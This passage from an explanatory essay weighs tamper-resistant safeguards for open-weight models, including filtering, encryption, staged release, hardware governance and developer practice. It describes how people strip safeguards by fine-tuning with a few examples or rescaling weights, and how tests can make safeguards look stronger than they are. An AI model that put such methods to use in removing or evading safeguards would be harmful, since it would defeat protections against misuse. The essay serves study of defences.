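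Hardware attestation would let the model run only on approved chips. Functional encryption gives a user a key that reveals only the result of one particular computation on encrypted data. Someone could then run an encrypted model without needing the developer to decrypt each answer, as they would with homomorphic encryption. Rosati and colleagues don't explain model compilation, but it presumably means releasing the model as a finished program from which users can't easily extract weights to train.

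None of these is close to protecting a large model. General-purpose functional encryption is about as impractical as iO, because the known constructions of iO are built mainly from it. According to Casper and colleagues, homomorphic encryption can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Kimi K3 has around 100,000 times as many. They expect hardware locking to help only in niche cases, because it needs specialised, secure machines that many users don't have.

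Even if these methods worked, they would replace open release with something more controlled. That may be the right choice for some models, but it doesn't make an open-weight model resist a determined person who holds its weights.

Rosati and colleagues have also kept working on slower training. Their October paper cites a July paper of their own on slowing training only for particular kinds of data. This is consistent with the February paper, which still recommends slowing training to guard against accidental damage by honest users.

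Researchers could also drop any safeguard whose attack cost doesn't grow faster than model size. The whole AI industry is making training cheaper, while a few small teams try to make tampering more expensive, so a safeguard that takes two years to develop could be obsolete by the time it is released. Concentrating on safeguards that get stronger as models grow would at least give those teams a chance of keeping up. By the growth rates estimated earlier, document filtering would fail this test, with an exponent of about 0.9, and filtering with suppression during pretraining would pass, with about 1.8.

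The rule is a sensible way to decide how to allocate compute, but it is too strict for deciding what developers should use. It is based only on compute, and the estimates come from models with about a billion weights or fewer. Filtering takes less than 1% of the compute of a training run, can protect against accidents, and makes refusal training work better on the filtered subject. A developer would be foolish to give up these benefits because a determined attacker can get past the filtering.

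### An owner who can change anything

*Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks*, a short position paper, argues that the ease of removing safeguards is a reason to strengthen them. One commenter doubted the future it imagines, questioning why an agent would keep following its developer's rules when its owner can rewrite its weights and the software around it. The commenter also asked why an agent couldn't look up dangerous text that the developer had filtered out of the training data but that is still on the internet, and imagined agents building new agents out of pieces of other open models.

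This objection is decisive against the goal of making every copy of the model obey permanently, but it has less force against the economic goal, which is only to make misuse expensive enough to deter some people.

The point about looking things up is harder to answer, because filtered models do use information from the prompt. Casper and colleagues reply, in part, that human experts find better answers on the web than beginners do because they know what to search for and which results to trust. A model without the relevant biology may search badly for the same reason. As far as Casper and colleagues know, nobody has tested this directly in large models on realistic tasks. Such a test would be one of the most useful experiments to run, since filtering is worth much less if web access makes up for the missing knowledge.

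A more basic doubt is whether safety can be a property of a model at all. A request to list every computer on a company's network that still runs outdated software could come from its security staff or from an attacker. The model gives both the same answer, and whether that answer is safe or harmful depends only on the context. This seems largely right for hacking and fraud, and it favours measures that act on people, accounts and targets. The doubt matters less for instructions to make a particular nerve agent, which have so few legitimate uses that a developer can leave them out of the model.

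### Remedies outside the weights

Only withholding the weights prevents all tampering with them, as long as nobody steals them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that some models could enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards. Withholding the weights also addresses a danger that tamper resistance can't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, and that those weaknesses are harder to find from outside.

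Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access is the wrong approach. Most countries can't train a leading model, so without open weights they would depend on a few foreign providers. Restriction would also push some users toward unofficial tools and smuggled chips, where nobody can monitor them. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. He also cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions on chips and chatbots, but not how many would find a substitute for a model whose weights had never left the developer.

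He also points out that hosted models have the same weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with ten examples, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI could respond by screening the training data or closing accounts, which the developer of an open model can't do.

Gomes would govern the hardware instead, using chips that keep a verifiable record of what they compute. His proposed rules begin by logging training runs above a certain size, but he also observes that the most dangerous modifications need hardly any computing, so the logs would miss them. His table of threats also proposes limits on chips that can't prove what they are running. These might catch more, though existing chips would escape the limits for years. He thinks persuading chip makers to take part is harder than the engineering.

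Staged release gives defenders time, and at least one major open developer has adopted it. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before offering wider access, and published the weights after its safety evaluations. This may have helped defenders prepare, but altered copies still appeared on Hugging Face later.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel want companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, as do Tse and colleagues. Like other physical controls, screening works whichever model the buyer used, but buyers can evade it by ordering from a company that doesn't screen. Against hacking, Özcan and her co-authors recommend stricter security standards for critical infrastructure and closer exchange between AI safety institutes and bodies such as NATO's Cyber Defence Centre. Open models can help here because defenders can run them on their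 own systems.

Tse and colleagues factor such measures into the decision to release a model. In their framework, a model should not be released when the danger it creates exceeds what the receiving society can absorb, so better defences allow the release of a more capable model. But published weights reach every country at once, and a threshold suited to a country that screens DNA orders and patches its hospitals' software would be too lax for one that does neither.

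### What evidence could settle

Three factual questions lie beneath much of this argument.

| Question | Why the answer matters | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cost of an attack grow faster than model size? | If so, methods like suppression might protect the largest models | Repeat the same attacks on models with tens of billions of weights |
| Is data or skill the main obstacle? | Filtering depends on good text being scarce, while AI agents could soon replace skill | Ask novices, with and without agents, to gather text on a harmless stand-in subject and retrain a filtered model |
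| How long is a delay useful? | A few months may be enough if defenders act in that time | Measure how quickly software owners fix flaws and DNA suppliers adopt screening |

Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens as models grow. The failure of a safeguard on a very large model would therefore release more dangerous ability and do more harm. That is a reason to test safeguards on larger models before either side of the debate extrapolates from small ones.

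In October experiments by Rosati and colleagues, rescaling the weights removed much of the filtered model's extra resistance. If that holds more widely, filtering protects a model mostly because an attacker has to work to find suitable text. Rosati and colleagues present the result as a limit on what filtering can certify, and say filtering can still be useful.

Thinking Machines argues that a model held back today can become safer to release as defences improve. It also argues that the stages of a release must move quickly, because defenders learn little of use from an outdated model.

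Other disagreements would remain even with perfect evidence. Suppose everyone agreed that removing a certain model's safeguard would cost $30,000. Gomes could still favour release, because he cares about countries that would otherwise rent their AI from abroad. Someone concerned mainly about a single attack that kills thousands could still oppose it. Casper and colleagues allow that releasing some models might enable acute misuse, while keeping others closed might concentrate power or hold back science. Better safeguards would narrow this disagreement by offering more of the benefit for less of the risk, but people would still have to decide how much risk the benefit is worth.

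People who value openness also have a selfish reason to support the research. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn that one serious misuse could end open release, and Casper and colleagues want to avoid a backlash too.

### False assurance

A weak safeguard can do harm if people believe it is strong. Tse and colleagues note that the tests used to assess defences can make safeguards look more durable than they are. A second commenter on the position paper worried that calling methods "promising" would make policymakers too optimistic, since nobody knows whether robust safeguards will exist in time and a pause in AI development might be the best option. The reply was that the paper should have said this more clearly.

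Whether this harm outweighs the benefit depends on how many extra releases the safeguard causes. Suppose developers have ten dangerous models and would publish eight of them anyway. A new safeguard cuts the expected harm from each release by a fifth, which leads them to publish the other two as well. If the harm from one unprotected release is 1, the safeguard prevents 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 and adds 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so total expected harm doesn't change. With only one extra release, it would prevent 1.6 and add 0.8.

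Most open developers currently seem to publish their models whether or not they have durable safeguards, so modest safeguards probably do more good than harm. That would change if a law or company policy allowed riskier releases because a safeguard existed. For this reason, the European Commission seems wise to refuse to count safeguards when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk.

Researchers can reduce the danger through how they report results. The UK AI Security Institute calls tamper-resistant fine-tuning a major frontier, and in the same passage states that people can undo current methods in minutes with dozens of examples. Rosati and colleagues add that a claim of resistance should hold for whichever rescaled version of the model trains fastest, because attackers can rescale the weights. Researchers should also report how much effort went into tuning the attack. By that standard,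 a paper that breaks a defence contributes as much as one that proposes a defence, and its contribution is probably more reliable.

### Would developers use a strong safeguard?

Few developers reported using even weak tamper-resistance methods in 2025. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten model families, taking the most downloaded release of that year from each of ten organisations.

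| Safety measure | Reports that mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Safety filtering or other curation of training data | 6 |
| Tests of the model after tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Training for tamper resistance | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Methods for tracing copies | 0 |

A company may do something without reporting it, and some of the six reports gave data curation only a sentence or two. Still, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without comparable evaluations within weeks after OpenAI published its tampering tests for gpt-oss.

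Developers' practices have improved since then. Z.ai, whose GLM-4.5 was one of the ten, staged the release of GLM-5.3 and co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Thinking Machines tested how dangerous fine-tuning could make its Inkling models. These measures all leave customers free to adapt the models. A safeguard that made fine-tuning difficult would remove one of the main reasons to choose an open model, so a developer that adopted it alone would probably lose users to competitors.

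Casper and colleagues point out that filtering is also risky, because a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again. They concede that private companies have little incentive to develop strong safeguards, and that academics face high risk and limited reward, because any method will resist only a limited amount of tampering. Some open developers also have licence terms or technical barriers that discourage outsiders from testing their safeguards in good faith. Companies would lose very little by removing those barriers.

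A strong safeguard would do little good unless nearly every leading open-weight developer adopted it, and competing companies in China, the United States and Europe are unlikely to do so voluntarily. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose shared standards with stricter release conditions for more capable models, perhaps limiting access to the most capable ones to verified users. A standard that gave credit for tamper resistance would need a test that developers couldn't easily game. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering tests, developers have a reason to build superficial safeguards that merely score well. Developing such a test is also tamper-resistance research, and it would be worth doing even if every current safeguard failed the test.
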